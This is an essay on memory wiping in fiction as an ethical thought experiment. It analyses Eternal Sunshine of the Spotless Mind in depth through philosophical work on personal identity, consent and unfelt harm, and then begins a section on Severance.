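# Memory wiping in fiction as an ethical thought experiment, from Eternal Sunshine to Severance, Westworld and Star Wars

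## Four things stories do to memory, and the ideas needed to judge them

Memory wiping is a fictional device in which someone deliberately uses technology to remove a character's memories. A well-known example is the 2004 romance *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. According to the film channel TCM's synopsis, Joel Barish learns that his former girlfriend Clementine has had a company called Lacuna remove him from her memory, and in his misery he demands the same treatment. Lacuna's technicians use his mementos of her to map the relevant memories in his brain, then come to his apartment and delete them overnight, beginning with the break-up. When they reach the happy memories, Joel, who is unconscious, tries to stop the process but fails. He wakes feeling hung over, with no idea that he has ever met her.

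Memory wiping in fiction is much older than the film. The earliest example in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Memory Edit* entry is Edward Bellamy's *Dr Heidenhoff's Process*, from 1880. Fictional wipes have since served very different purposes. The secret agents of *Men in Black* (1997) wipe witnesses' memories as a security routine. In Alfred Bester's *The Demolished Man* (1953) the authorities do it to salvage something from a criminal, and in Jack Vance's *Night Lamp* (1996) a boy loses the knowledge of his mother's torture and death for his own good. Memory wiping interests philosophers because it separates things that ordinarily go together, such as a living body and its past, or a loss and the awareness of it.

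### Erasing, partitioning, resetting, replacing

Lacuna's method is erasure, which removes chosen memories and leaves the rest. In *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler (2022) points out that Joel would have to lose a great many memories, because his memories of a former partner are bound up with everything that happened in her company. Erler also separates erasure from "blunting", which leaves the facts in place but dulls the pain of remembering them. Blunting sounds more moderate, so anyone defending erasure has to explain why blunting would not be enough. Erler answers that some facts are painful in themselves. A man who clearly remembers doing something shameful may feel guilty however calm he is.

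A partition divides one brain's memories into sets that are never available together, without removing any of them. In the television series *Severance* (2022–), office workers have an implant that switches them from one set to the other on the way to their desks. The series calls the one who exists only at work the "innie" and the one who exists only outside it the "outie."

A reset returns a mind to an earlier saved state, usually so that somebody can use it again. The park in *Westworld* (2016–2022) resets its hosts, artificial people built to entertain guests, after guests have shot or assaulted them. Unlike erasure, which removes memories of a particular subject, a reset removes everything the host has experienced since the last save, good or bad. The park can reset the same host repeatedly.

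Replacement puts false or borrowed memories in place of real ones, or where there were none. Rachael in *Blade Runner* (1982) is an artificial adult with another woman's childhood memories. Erler notes that false memories could fill the puzzling gaps left by erasure, but that they need not deceive anyone. A customer who remembers having them implanted can recognise them as fiction.

Stories mix these freely. In *Dollhouse* (2009–2010), technicians store a person's original mind, load an invented one to suit a client, and clear the brain again after each job.

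### What goes and what stays

"Memory" covers several capacities, and fictional wipes rarely affect all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) describes episodic memory as memory of events a person has lived through, such as speaking at a conference in Budapest. Semantic memory is factual knowledge, such as knowing that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. Procedural memory is skill, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle.

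Semantic memory includes facts about one's own life as well as the rest of the world. Someone may know that she visited a tower as a child only because her parents told her. At the end of *Eternal Sunshine*, Joel and Clementine regain this kind of knowledge when they receive the tapes on which they had explained why they wanted to forget each other. They still have no episodic memory of the evenings they spent together.

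According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, the brain stores the skill of cycling in different parts from the facts and experiences that go with it, so a machine that erased one and spared the other is conceivable. No such machine exists. When Erler reviewed the science, researchers had removed a learned fear in mice, but selective erasure of human memories for facts and events remained speculative.

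Most wipes in fiction erase episodic memory, but Erler observes that they usually erase the associated facts as well. Joel forgets both his days with Clementine and that she exists. General knowledge and skills survive. A new worker in *Severance* can name a US state but cannot say which one she was born in. Something less definite may survive too. On the morning after his wipe, Joel rushes to catch a train to Montauk, where he and Clementine first met, with what TCM calls "an inexplicable urgency".

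| Work | Who undergoes it, and at whose hands | What goes | What stays | Did they agree? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2004) | Joel, Clementine and Lacuna's receptionist; Lacuna | One former lover | Skills, character, the rest of the past | Yes | No, though tapes reveal it |
| *Severance* (2022–) | Office workers; Lumon Industries | For the innie, life outside; for the outie, working hours | Language, general knowledge, skills | The outie did; the innie did not | Perhaps, at great risk |
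| *Dollhouse* (2009–2010) | "Actives"; the Rossum Corporation | The original mind, then each invented one | The body and stray traces | Most signed, some under duress | Yes, from storage |
| *Star Wars: Revenge of the Sith* (2005) | The droid C-3PO; Bail Organa gives the order | His past with his maker | Languages, manners, personality | No | Not in this film |
| *Detroit: Become Human* (2018) | Kara, a household android; a repair shop | Her earlier time with the family | Domestic skills | No | No, though she finds clues |
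| *All Systems Red* (2017), the first Murderbot story | A security construct; the company that owns it | Most of its memory of a massacre | Skills and blurred traces | No | No |
| *Star Trek: Voyager*, "Latent Image" (1999) | The ship's holographic Doctor; Captain Janeway | A choice between two dying patients | Medical skill, personality | No | Yes |
| *Westworld* (2016–2022) | Hosts; the park's staff | Each run through the park's story | Character and, later, fragments | No | Yes, some hosts come to remember |
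| *Total Recall* (1990) | Douglas Quaid; his former masters | Apparently, his life as an agent | Combat skills | His earlier self says so on a recording | Left open, like much else in the film |
| *Blade Runner* (1982) | Rachael; the Tyrell Corporation | Nothing; she gains a childhood | Whatever she has lived herself | No | No |
| *Moon* (2009) | Clones of Sam Bell; Lunar Industries | Nothing; each gains the original's past | Whatever each has lived himself | No | No |

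Ordinary humans in these stories nearly always sign an agreement, even if their consent is flawed, but nobody asks the machines or the clones for theirs.

### The same individual, or only a similar one

Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two droids fresh from the same production line may be qualitatively identical, but they are still two droids. Joel is numerically the same man at forty as he was at four, though he has changed greatly. Theories of personal identity are about numerical identity, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry makes clear. Everyday speech blurs the two. Someone who says a woman "isn't the same person" since her illness assumes that she still exists and has changed. A viewer who says this about a wiped character might mean the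 same thing, or might mean that the character has ceased to exist, and the two claims call for quite different responses.

Most wipe stories rely on an account of personal identity that is more than three hundred years old. In *An essay concerning human understanding*, the English philosopher John Locke defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thing at different times and places. He held that a person extends as far back as their consciousness reaches, which most readers take to mean as far as they remember. If a man permanently loses the memory of part of his life, he is still the same man, meaning the same living human animal, but he is no longer the same person as the one who did those things. Locke also imagined a partition, in which two consciousnesses share one body, one by day and one by night, with no access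 to each other. He thought they would be as distinct as Socrates and Plato. This mattered to him because he used "person" as a legal and moral term for whoever can fairly answer for an act.

The memory account fails as it stands. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid described an officer who remembers stealing apples as a boy and later becomes a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the theft. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general should be the boy, but by the same test he is not. Joseph Butler objected that the test is circular, because people can remember only their own experiences, so calling something a memory already assumes whose it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) lists a third objection alongside these two, that people seem to survive amnesia.

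Modern followers of Locke repaired his theory in stages. They let the links overlap, so that the general is connected to the boy through the officer. They replaced memory with "quasi-memory", a recollection caused in the right way by an experience that someone had, not necessarily the person recalling it. They also added other links: intentions that lead to acts, lasting beliefs and desires, and similarity of character. The result is psychological continuity, the view that a person persists through overlapping chains of these connections, provided that there are enough of them and only one later being has them. Because of the first condition, a volunteer who receives one real memory of someone else's walk in Antarctica does not become the walker. The second is needed because one individual cannot be identical with two.

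On this view Joel easily survives his night with Lacuna, because nearly all of his links are intact. An innie is a harder case, because innie and outie share many skills but almost no memories. When a host is reset, the host who wakes inherits her mind from the saved copy, as yesterday's host did, but if the reset is thorough she inherits nothing from yesterday's host.

Animalists reject the whole approach. They hold that each of us is a living human organism and persists as long as that organism does, whatever happens to its memories. The two camps disagree about a case from Bernard Williams, a wipe with replacement in which Charlie loses all his memories and receives accurate ones of Guy Fawkes's life. An animalist would say he is still Charlie, despite having Fawkes's memories. The main argument for animalism, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*,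 is that there is clearly a human animal in Charlie's chair and that it seems to think. If Charlie is something other than that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair. An objection is that if surgeons moved a woman's brain to a new body, most people would expect her to wake up there, but an animalist has to say that she stayed behind with an empty skull.

Animalism is a claim about human beings. It allows for persons who are not organisms, such as intelligent robots, so it doesn't settle what a reset does to a host or a droid. Locke's account applies to both, because it doesn't depend on what a thinking thing is made of.

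Derek Parfit's argument would make this dispute less important. He held that what people have reason to care about in survival is the psychological links, not identity. If he is right, a wipe could destroy much of what matters in a life even if the same individual wakes up afterwards.

### Who can be wronged

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Personhood is the standing of a being that reasons, is aware of itself over time and can direct its own life. A being can have moral status without being a person. A dog has moral status if there is some reason to spare it pain for its own sake, whether or not it reflects on its past. Human infants don't meet Locke's definition of a person, but most people give them what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls full moral status. This includes a very strong presumption against killing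 them, experimenting on them or making them suffer, even to save several others. So a droid would not have to be a person for its owner to wrong it.

We can have reasons to treat a being well without owing it anything. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might teach them to be cruel to humans. A parent could stop a child kicking a droid for the same reason, for the sake of other people rather than the droid. A being can also lose less than another without having lower moral status. Some philosophers hold that death is much worse for a human adult than for a rabbit because the human loses more, which is compatible with the two having equal status. Likewise, if wiping a machine's memory of a single afternoon is less bad than wiping a person's memory of a marriage, the reason may only be that the machine loses less.

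### What the stories can test

In a thought experiment, someone imagines a situation, works out what would happen and draws a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) uses a 1971 case by Judith Thomson as its moral example. A woman wakes to find that music lovers have connected her, without asking, to an unconscious violinist who will die unless she stays attached for nine months. Most people judge that she may unhook herself. Thomson concluded that a right to life is not a right to whatever one needs to stay alive, and that a familiar argument against abortion relies on confusing the two.

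That judgement is an intuition, an immediate moral response to a case before applying any theory. Intuitions can be fragile. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in black and white, and who seems to learn something new when she first sees a red tomato. In Daniel Dennett's version, Mary is shown a bright blue banana and spots the trick at once, because she knows how a banana should affect her eyes. If retelling the story this way can shift the verdict, some of the original conviction came from how the story was told.

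Films and novels carry far more of this incidental detail than philosophers' cases do, whatever one thinks about whether a film can argue. A useful habit is to strip it out and look again. Christopher Grau, in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind and the Morality of Memory*, does so with Lacuna, whose staff are careless, stoned and bad at keeping secrets. He sets all that aside and asks whether a safe and reliable wipe would still be objectionable. Six intuitions that the stories prompt deserve the same treatment:

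1. A forgotten loss is still a loss. Joel will never miss Clementine, and viewers pity him anyway. If they are right to, there is such a thing as deprivation harm, which is being worse off for losing something good whether or not one ever feels it.
2. A full wipe is a death. Locke's account supports this. Animalists must deny it of any human being whose body lives on.
3. Agreeing beforehand is not enough. The doubt is about advance consent, agreement given now to something that will be done to a later self who may object, and it grows if the later self is somebody else.
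4. Wiping property is mere upkeep. Bail Organa orders C-3PO's wipe in passing, as one might order a repair. Ownership may settle who is allowed to do it, but whether it wrongs the droid depends on the droid's moral status.
5. Forgotten suffering does not count. *Westworld*'s business depends on this, and it sits badly with the pity for Joel: if forgetting cannot cancel a loss, it is hard to see how it cancels a pain.
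6. Memories make the person. Anyone who believes this has a short route to the claim that a full wipe kills, and some explaining to do about Rachael, whose childhood memories are not hers.

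## Choosing to forget a lover: Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind

Lacuna's memory wipes are the easiest in these stories to defend, because its patients are adults, nobody owns them, and they asked for the procedure. Joel also survives it on both of the main theories of personal identity. So if viewers are right to feel that he has made a terrible mistake, the problem must be the forgetting itself or how he came to agree to it.

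### A night with Lacuna

Joel finds out about the procedure by accident, when a friend shows him a card. In the first draft of Charlie Kaufman's screenplay, the card states that Clementine Kruczynski has had Joel Barish erased from her memory, and adds, "Please never mention their relationship to her again." He goes to Lacuna's office, where the founder, Dr Howard Mierzwiak, sends him home to fetch everything that reminds him of her, such as gifts, journal entries and things they bought together. After Joel tapes his reasons for wanting her erased, a technician maps his memories of her by showing him the objects one at a time while a scanner records how his brain responds. That night two technicians use the map to erase the memories, working backwards to the day the couple met.

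When Joel asks about the risk of brain damage, Mierzwiak replies that technically the procedure is brain damage, about as bad as a night of heavy drinking, and "nothing you'll miss". Most of the philosophical argument about the film is over whether it should reassure Joel that he won't miss what he loses.

The procedure also depends on people who never agreed to it. Clementine's friends have to behave as though a long relationship never happened, which Grau thinks could be a serious burden. Erler argues that no society could justifiably require this by law, because doing so would restrict other people's freedom to speak. He also doubts that the secret would last, because if clinics like Lacuna were common, anyone might suspect that they had once been a customer and start asking around.

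The story centers on three patients. Clementine goes first. Her reasons stay unclear, since she calls herself vindictive but a friend says she did it almost as a lark. Joel follows, partly to get even but mostly to stop hurting. The third is Mary Svevo, Lacuna's receptionist. During Joel's wipe she kisses Mierzwiak, her employer, who is married and much older. His wife catches them, and Mary learns that she and Mierzwiak had an earlier affair that Lacuna erased from her memory. She then mails the company's confidential records to its clients.

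### Happiness at the price of truth

Grau (2006) first concedes a good deal to Lacuna. Classical utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that brings about the most happiness and the least suffering. Lacuna fails that test in the film because its leaks make nearly everyone miserable, but a competent and discreet staff could avoid that problem. Painful memories often teach useful lessons, yet some do far more harm than good, and a person can usually learn the same lessons another way. In those cases a utilitarian should approve of the wipe. If a wipe were the best way to increase happiness, utilitarianism would also make it a duty, apparently even when the person refused.

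Forgetting a lover might not bring happiness. The online magazine How We Get To Next describes an experiment in which people watched film clips chosen to make them happy or sad, then rated their mood several times over the next half hour. The mood lasted even in people who could recall nothing of the clips. A mood that lasts half an hour is very different from heartbreak, but the result shows that a feeling can outlast the memory of its cause. A customer who woke up sad with no idea why might be worse off than before. Grau adds in a note that once the public knew the procedure existed, nobody could be sure that a large part of their own life hadn't been erased from their memory, and a careful utilitarian would have to count that unease.

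Even if the wipe does make people happier, there may be reasons to refuse it, and Grau next turns to a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines an "experience machine" that can give anyone any experience they like. A person floating in its tank, with electrodes on the brain, would be convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in for life, and that their refusal shows they care about more than how life feels. They want to actually do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in touch with reality. Lacuna takes experiences away while Nozick's machine supplies them, but in both cases the customer gives up truth for happiness.

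A critic will ask why truth matters when it brings only misery. Grau admits that he can't give a further reason, but points out that the critic can't say why pleasant experience matters either, since every justification stops somewhere. That seems fair, and it supports counting truth among the things worth caring about, but it doesn't show how much weight to give it.

The comparison with Nozick's experience machine is also weaker than it seems, because Joel gives up one person, while Nozick's customer permanently gives up nearly all contact with the world. The machine fills the mind with false beliefs, whereas a wipe mostly leaves a gap, and someone who forgets where he spent Christmas doesn't thereby believe anything false. But Joel's case is worse than ordinary forgetting because he will forget the choice as well. He will believe that he has never met Clementine, and will sincerely say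 so to anyone who asks.

Some of the reluctance to plug in may simply be attachment to the life one already has. Mary's story is a useful test of this explanation, because she is already living the altered life when she hears the truth, and she still doesn't want to be kept in ignorance. Grau quotes a line from the shooting script in which she reads Mierzwiak a remark by the American revolutionary Patrick Henry about being willing to know the worst. A fictional case proves little, but Erler expects real customers to behave in much the same way, and thinks that most people who knew they had erased something would eventually find out what it was.

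Erler also responds to the objection that memory is too unreliable for its loss to make anyone's life less truthful. The psychologists Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked people how they had heard about the 1986 Challenger disaster, once soon afterwards and again two and a half years later. The later accounts scored an average of 2.95 out of 7 for accuracy. But a study of how people remembered 11 September 2001 found about 70 per cent accuracy after three years. More importantly, people tend to keep the gist of an event while losing the details, and Erler thinks the gist is most of what truthful living requires. Joel may well misremember who said what in the last quarrel, but Lacuna also erases his accurate memory that he loved Clementine and that it ended badly.

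The wipe does deprive Joel of some truth, but it doesn't follow that he is wrong to choose it. Erler borrows the case of a young scientist who humiliates himself at a conference. Keeping the memory might drive him to great work, while erasing it would let him live more calmly but achieve less. Erler says that keeping it would be better, but that it seems harsh to call erasing it wrong. He also describes a compromise in which the scientist deletes the painful scenes but still knows that they happened. Joel would then know that he had spent years with Clementine but be unable to picture any of them. This would address most of the worry about living a lie, so anyone who still pities him must think he has lost something besides truth.

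### A loss nobody feels

Grau argues, against Mierzwiak, that losing his memories can harm Joel even if he never misses them. He draws on Thomas Nagel's essay on death, which describes a man whose friends betray him, mock him behind his back and despise him while being polite to his face. If harm had to be felt, none of this would be a misfortune for the man as long as he never found out, which most people find very hard to accept. Grau adopts the philosopher Steven Luper's distinction between harms that wound and harms that deprive, and puts the harm to Lacuna's patients in the second group. Their choosing the procedure doesn't rule out harm, since people often harm themselves.

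Joel's memory wipe is in one way easier to explain as a loss than death is. Philosophers who think death deprives people of something struggle to say when the victim suffers the loss, since a dead person no longer exists. Joel is still alive the morning after the wipe, so there is someone to suffer the loss.

It is harder to say what Joel has lost. Pity for him doesn't by itself refute the simple view of harm, because a hedonist can count the loss of a happy memory as a loss of future pleasure. When Lacuna deletes the night Joel and Clementine spent lying on a frozen river, he loses any pleasure he might have taken in remembering it. Testing whether he loses anything more requires imagining a Joel who would only ever have remembered that night with pain, and people will disagree much more about whether he too is worse off without the memory.

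Julia Driver (2009) describes a relevant case in *Memory, desire, and value in Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. Grau retells it in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the Routledge collection that includes Driver's essay. A skier has an accident and completely forgets his wife and children. His family tell him everything about their life together, so he has all the facts, but he doesn't regain the memories or the particular feelings for these people that depended on them. Nearly everyone will agree that he has lost something important other than information. This suggests that Joel would still lose something under Erler's compromise, which keeps the facts but removes the scenes.

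It would be odd if Joel's loss were as tragic as the skier's. The skier still has a wife and children waiting for him, and his relationships with them depended on his memories. Joel's relationship is over, and he has lost an attachment he was trying to end.

### Using oneself as a means

Grau next considers self-respect. Immanuel Kant held that persons have a dignity beyond price because they are free and rational, so nobody may treat a person, including oneself, merely as a tool. Kant wrote that a man who kills himself to escape a painful situation uses his own person as a means to "maintain a tolerable condition". Grau thinks the same description fits Lacuna's patients, who damage their minds to feel better. He compares the wipe with the treatment in *A Clockwork Orange* (1971), which leaves a violent young man unable to commit violent acts but doesn't persuade him that they are wrong.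 Both treat the mind as a broken mechanism. Kant also objected to drunkenness, because a drunk uses his freedom to take away his freedom. A person who destroys their own knowledge similarly narrows their later choices.

Taken strictly, this would also condemn someone who takes a sleeping pill before a flight, since they too use a chemical to keep their mind in a tolerable condition. Kant allowed a man to have a limb amputated to save his life, and a person whose memories stop them from working or sleeping could say that a wipe is more like amputation than suicide. Grau accepts that Kant's views here are controversial and relies partly on the characters. Clementine drinks too much, Joel is depressed and Mary is insecure, so their decision looks like one more way of hurting themselves. That may well be true of these three, but it would be harder to say of a steadier customer who made the same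 request.

### What Joel refuses and what Mary accepted

Lacuna's patients agree to the procedure, whereas prisoners don't usually agree to have their personalities altered. Grau replies that the person who wakes up afterwards probably wouldn't agree, and gives Mary as an example. But Mary can object only because she found out that her memory had been erased. When the wipe works, the patient doesn't know about it and has no opinion of it, so only patients for whom it failed can complain later.

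Joel's objection is better evidence, because he makes it while he still has memories to save. He is glad to lose the quarrels, but when the erasure reaches the good days, he begs Mierzwiak to let him keep just one memory, then tries to call off the procedure. Finally, he flees with Clementine into parts of his past where she doesn't belong, such as his childhood, to hide from the machine. The technicians see only that he has disappeared from the map, so they call in Mierzwiak, who puts him back on it.

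Joel's wish to stop the erasure resembles an ordinary withdrawal of consent. When a conscious patient says stop, a doctor normally has to stop, but Joel can't say it, and Lacuna has given him no other way to signal. He is also in something like a dream, pleading with a woman who isn't there. According to Grau, Kaufman remarks on the DVD commentary that this Clementine "is really Joel talking to himself". Someone could reasonably hold that Joel's signed consent should count for more, because he was awake and thinking when he gave it and is merely frightened in the dream.

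The dreaming Joel knows more, which counts in his favour. Valerie Tiberius (2009), in *Bad memories, good decisions, and the three Joels*, compares Joel at different stages. As Grau summarises her chapter, "bitter" Joel, fresh from the break-up, is a poor judge because people tend to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end, and he signs with the end in mind. "Spotless" Joel, after the wipe, lacks the relevant information. The "sadder but wiser" Joel, who has heard the tapes and is no longer angry, is best placed to decide about Clementine, but he exists only because Lacuna's secret got out. The dreaming Joel is a fourth, who has just relived the whole relationship, good days included, and wants it back.

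If that is why his refusal matters, Lacuna could meet the objection by taking patients through their memories first, sending them home for a month and asking again. Some would still want the wipe, and Joel's protest would be no argument against their choice. This precaution wouldn't suit everyone. Tiberius observes that if the relationship had been abusive, the bitter partner might have been the one seeing clearly, and a clinic that made her dwell on the good days would be doing her a disservice. Lacuna also has little reason to take the precaution, since it makes its money from people who go ahead. Andy Miah (2009), in *Blessed Are the Forgetful*, finds in the film a challenge to this commercial model of medicine and to altering the biology of healthy people.

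Mary's consent has a different flaw. It was real, but not free enough to justify Mierzwiak erasing her memory of their affair. He tells her that she wanted the procedure, and nothing in the film shows him forcing her. As a Lacuna employee, she also had a better chance than most customers of understanding what it did. But the offer came from her lover, who ran the clinic where she worked and had a marriage to protect. Grau observes that Mierzwiak encouraged the wipe and used it to evade responsibility. Mary could hardly refuse without risking her job or his affection, and nobody at Lacuna could have given her independent advice. A hospital would not let a surgeon operate on his mistress to remove evidence of their affair, even if she were willing.

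Mierzwiak treated Mary even worse after the erasure. The Take's *What is the message of Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* notes that he kept her on "for some reason", so that she saw him every day and fell for him again. When she kisses him, he knows their history and she doesn't. Patrick, one of the technicians, similarly courts Clementine with Joel's mementos and words. Driver treats taking advantage of someone's memory loss as plainly immoral (though she attributes Patrick's actions to his colleague Stan). The wrong is clear without a theory about the value of truth, because each man is using knowledge the woman once had about her own life and keeping it from her.

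### The one who gets forgotten

Clementine's memory wipe clearly harms Joel, who is hurt as soon as he hears about it. Grau imagines a version of the story in which Joel has moved abroad, lost touch with their friends and never finds out, and he thinks Clementine has still wronged him. Wiping out every trace of an old lover shows a different kind of disrespect from burning his letters, one closer to slander. Grau also imagines a drug that would make all of a person's memories of an ex-spouse false and unflattering. Taking it would be immoral even if the ex-spouse never knew, and removing the memories also falsifies the record, by omission.

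Grau draws the principle behind this from the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch, who held that much of morality consists in paying attention to other people and trying to see them as they are, even when self-pity and resentment distort our view. Grau argues that if people ought to look carefully at each other, they also ought not to destroy what they have seen. He thinks Clementine should leave her own history undistorted, even if she doesn't remember Joel fondly.

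The comparison with slander doesn't hold up well, because slander and the imagined drug both leave somebody with a false, hostile view of the victim, whereas Clementine is left with no view of Joel at all. Owing attention to the people one lives among is also different from owing it for life to someone one has left. For the philosopher Avishai Margalit, whom Grau discusses, the obligation to remember depends on wanting to be in caring relationships. If so, Clementine may owe Joel very little, since she wants nothing more to do with him. Grau doubts that the obligation is optional, but then he needs to explain why it wouldn't bind a woman to remember a man who beat her. He allows that the degree of wrongdoing varies with the motive, and says that even a wipe done for the best of reasons can be a misfortune for the person erased. Perhaps it can, but it is hard to see why the man's misfortune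 should matter to the woman he beat.

Driver finds a harm here but doesn't propose any such duty. She was shocked for Joel's sake when she first saw the film, and her essay tries to explain why. In Grau's summary, she argues that being forgotten harms people who want to be remembered, provided the desire is "operational", meaning that it connects with the rest of what they care about and do. Joel's wish for Clementine to remember him meets this condition, unlike a passing wish for a stranger to remember one's face. Yet Driver says that a general rule against erasing memories would be "much too radical", and she treats the harm to Joel as one of the things to weigh.

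This is the more convincing position, partly because anyone can have operational desires. A stalker's wish to be remembered may shape everything he does, but the woman who frustrates it does not wrong him. If Driver is right about Joel, then Joel has suffered a real loss, but Clementine may still have been within her rights.

### Mary posts the files

Mary's last act is to send hundreds of strangers reminders of what they paid to forget. A strict utilitarian would see this as needlessly destructive, yet audiences tend to side with her. Grau thinks this is because the patients were already suffering a harm of deprivation, though they couldn't feel it, and she is trying to undo it. He says only that she *may* be justified, since the pain she causes could outweigh the good and the patients had consented to the erasure. But he argues that if unfelt harms didn't exist, her act would be obviously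 wrong, and viewers don't find it so.

Viewers may have other reasons for siding with Mary. She has just discovered that her boss used the procedure to cover up an affair, and she exposes Lacuna as a whistleblower would. Viewers also want Joel and Clementine to learn the truth, and hardly think about the other envelopes. Some of those could be going to people who had erased the memory of a rape or the death of a child. Erler allows that there can be an ethical obligation not to remind someone of a painful event they have managed to forget, and these clients would have a strong claim not to be reminded. Mary could have kept the records safe and given them to anyone who asked. That would have respected the patients who wanted the truth without forcing it on the rest, although patients who didn't know they had undergone the procedure wouldn't have known to ask. The tapes can't fully repair the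 damage either, since they leave people roughly where Driver's skier is.

### Severe trauma, and what people say they would choose

Grau adds a postscript on real drugs. By 2004 doctors had given some trauma patients medicines that blunt memories rather than erase them. The President's Council on Bioethics, a US government advisory body chaired by the conservative Leon Kass, warned against them in its report *Beyond Therapy*. Grau picks out three of its arguments, namely that the happiness these drugs bring would be shallow, that the drugs encourage people to deny the natural limits of human life, and that they tamper with personal identity.

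He rejects most of this, though he shares the Council's wariness of memory removal. He finds its idea of happiness too narrow because it comes close to equating being happy with being a good citizen, and he would rather say that people care about a meaningful life as well as a happy one. He thinks the Council's talk of limits rests on a contentious religious view of human nature. Plenty of harmless activities also change who a person is, so the question is whether the change is for the better. The law professor Adam Kolber also answered the Council, arguing for a degree of "freedom of memory".

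Grau then concedes that the effects of severe trauma can override the duty to remember, and that it would be cruel to refuse relief to someone in that state. This is surely right, but it conflicts with his earlier appeal to Kant, whom he quoted as saying that duties to oneself are "independent of all advantage". If enough suffering can override these duties, they aren't independent of advantage, and the charge of self-mutilation becomes one consideration among several. Grau is therefore much closer to Driver on whether a wipe is permissible than his essay first suggests, and they disagree mainly about how much pain is enough to justify one.

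A medical diagnosis won't settle that. *Emotion and memory can't be safely separated*, a November 2025 article by Dominic Wilkinson, describes a treatment in which patients take the blood-pressure drug propranolol an hour before deliberately recalling what happened to them. Researchers have tried it on people with adjustment disorder, an excessive emotional reaction to an event, after a partner's betrayal. More than a year after learning of her husband's infidelity, one woman compared the pain to a monster clawing out her heart. After three sessions the pain had faded and she could get on with her life. The treatment doesn't erase memories, and Wilkinson calls the evidence for it mixed and urges caution. Still, her complaint was close to Joel's, and it had been diagnosed as adjustment disorder.

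Members of the public are warier than most of these philosophers. In *Attitudes about memory dampening drugs depend on context and country*, Newman, Berkowitz and colleagues (2011) asked Americans and New Zealanders to imagine being attacked. Some imagined being a soldier on a peacekeeping mission, others a restaurant manager walking home from work. The researchers then asked whether they should receive a drug to dampen the memory and whether they would want to take it. The reaction was mostly negative, but Americans who imagined being the soldier were more in favour of having access to the drug than those who imagined being the civilian.

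In *My spotless mind*, Lauren Gravitz gives figures for what appears to be the same research, which she credits to the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, one of its co-authors. Of nearly 1,000 people, more than 80 per cent said they would refuse the drug, and 46 per cent thought nobody should have the choice.

So many people who would refuse the drug themselves did not object to others taking it, which is roughly Driver and Erler's position. The difference between the soldier and the civilian is harder to reconcile with any of the arguments above. It suggests that people were judging who deserves relief as well as how badly they need it. The study is limited as evidence about Lacuna because it concerned an assault rather than a love affair, and a drug that leaves the memory in place. Participants also had to imagine their distress, and someone a year into real distress, like Wilkinson's patient,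 may answer differently.

### Without the bungling and the reunion

Grau sets Lacuna's incompetence aside when he argues against the wipe, but he doesn't think it is there just for laughs. He once worked in a one-hour photo lab where some of his colleagues copied customers' pictures that they liked, and he finds Patrick's theft of Clementine's mementos entirely believable. He suspects that a technology for editing people would teach its operators to treat them as objects. That is a good reason to regulate such a clinic closely, but it doesn't show that every wipe is wrong.

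If Lacuna did its work perfectly, no files leaked, and Joel and Clementine never met again, much of what makes the film upsetting would be gone. Nobody would exploit anyone, and Joel would never learn that Clementine had erased him, so he would lose his main reason for going to Lacuna. If he went anyway, he would still ask in the middle of the night to keep one memory, and lose it. That could happen even if the staff were sober, although a better consent procedure might prevent it.

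The reunion is a less reliable guide because it supports both sides. It makes the wipes look like a mistake, since the couple evidently still want each other. But Grau admits that the flawed wipes may have given them a second chance they couldn't have had otherwise. Critics disagree about what sort of chance it is. In the Routledge collection, as Grau reports, David Reeve argues that there are grounds for hope because reliving his past during the procedure has changed Joel for the better. If the reliving helped him, a therapist could offer that without the deletion. Troy Jollimore thinks the ending would be happy even if the couple repeated every mistake, because they hear the worst about each other on the tapes and say "okay" anyway.

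If Joel and Clementine had parted for good in that corridor, Joel would have lost the same memories and the case against the wipe would be no weaker, though it might feel weaker to an audience. A friend of Tiberius remembered the film as a bleak story in which the lovers learn the truth and go their separate ways. She had first seen it during a painful break-up, and she was stunned when Tiberius played her the last scene again.

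## Two sets of memories in one body: is ending a Severance innie a death?

Joel, in *Eternal Sunshine*, loses a few years of his past and goes on living as himself. The office workers in *Severance* keep everything they have experienced somewhere in their brains, but none of them can recall all of it. When one of them leaves the company for good, the outie (the self outside work) goes home as usual and the innie (the self at work) never wakes again. Innies talk about this as death, while an outie is more likely to think of it as changing jobs.

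### What the chip divides

The chip that Lumon Industries puts in its severed workers' brains switches them between innie and outie at a boundary, usually the elevator to the "severed floor". Mark Scout, a former history teacher, takes a severed job because he is grieving for his wife, Gemma. For eight hours a day he doesn't know he was ever married. Kreuder (2022) points out in *Severance, Identity and Work* that the last thing an innie remembers each morning is walking to the exit the day before. An innie has no evenings or weekends, only one office day after another.

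Both selves keep language, skills and general knowledge, but the general knowledge has gaps. The newest worker, Helly R., can't recall the colour of her mother's eyes, but that is a personal memory, which the chip is meant to hide. An essay at Medical Health Humanities points to a different kind of gap in the second season's finale, when Helly knows that there is an equator but isn't sure whether it is a continent. Either the chip also hides some general knowledge by mistake, or the show's writers wanted a joke.

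It is harder to say whether the two selves share a temperament. Licon, in *To Thine Own Selves Be True*, describes them as "temperamentally aligned". Helly's outie, Helena Eagan, whose father runs Lumon, doesn't fit this well. Church Life Journal's *Severance* finds her so ruthless beside the likeable Helly that it seems natural to see two different people. But they are equally stubborn, and the same temperament might have produced both, since only Helena has had a lifetime of being an Eagan.

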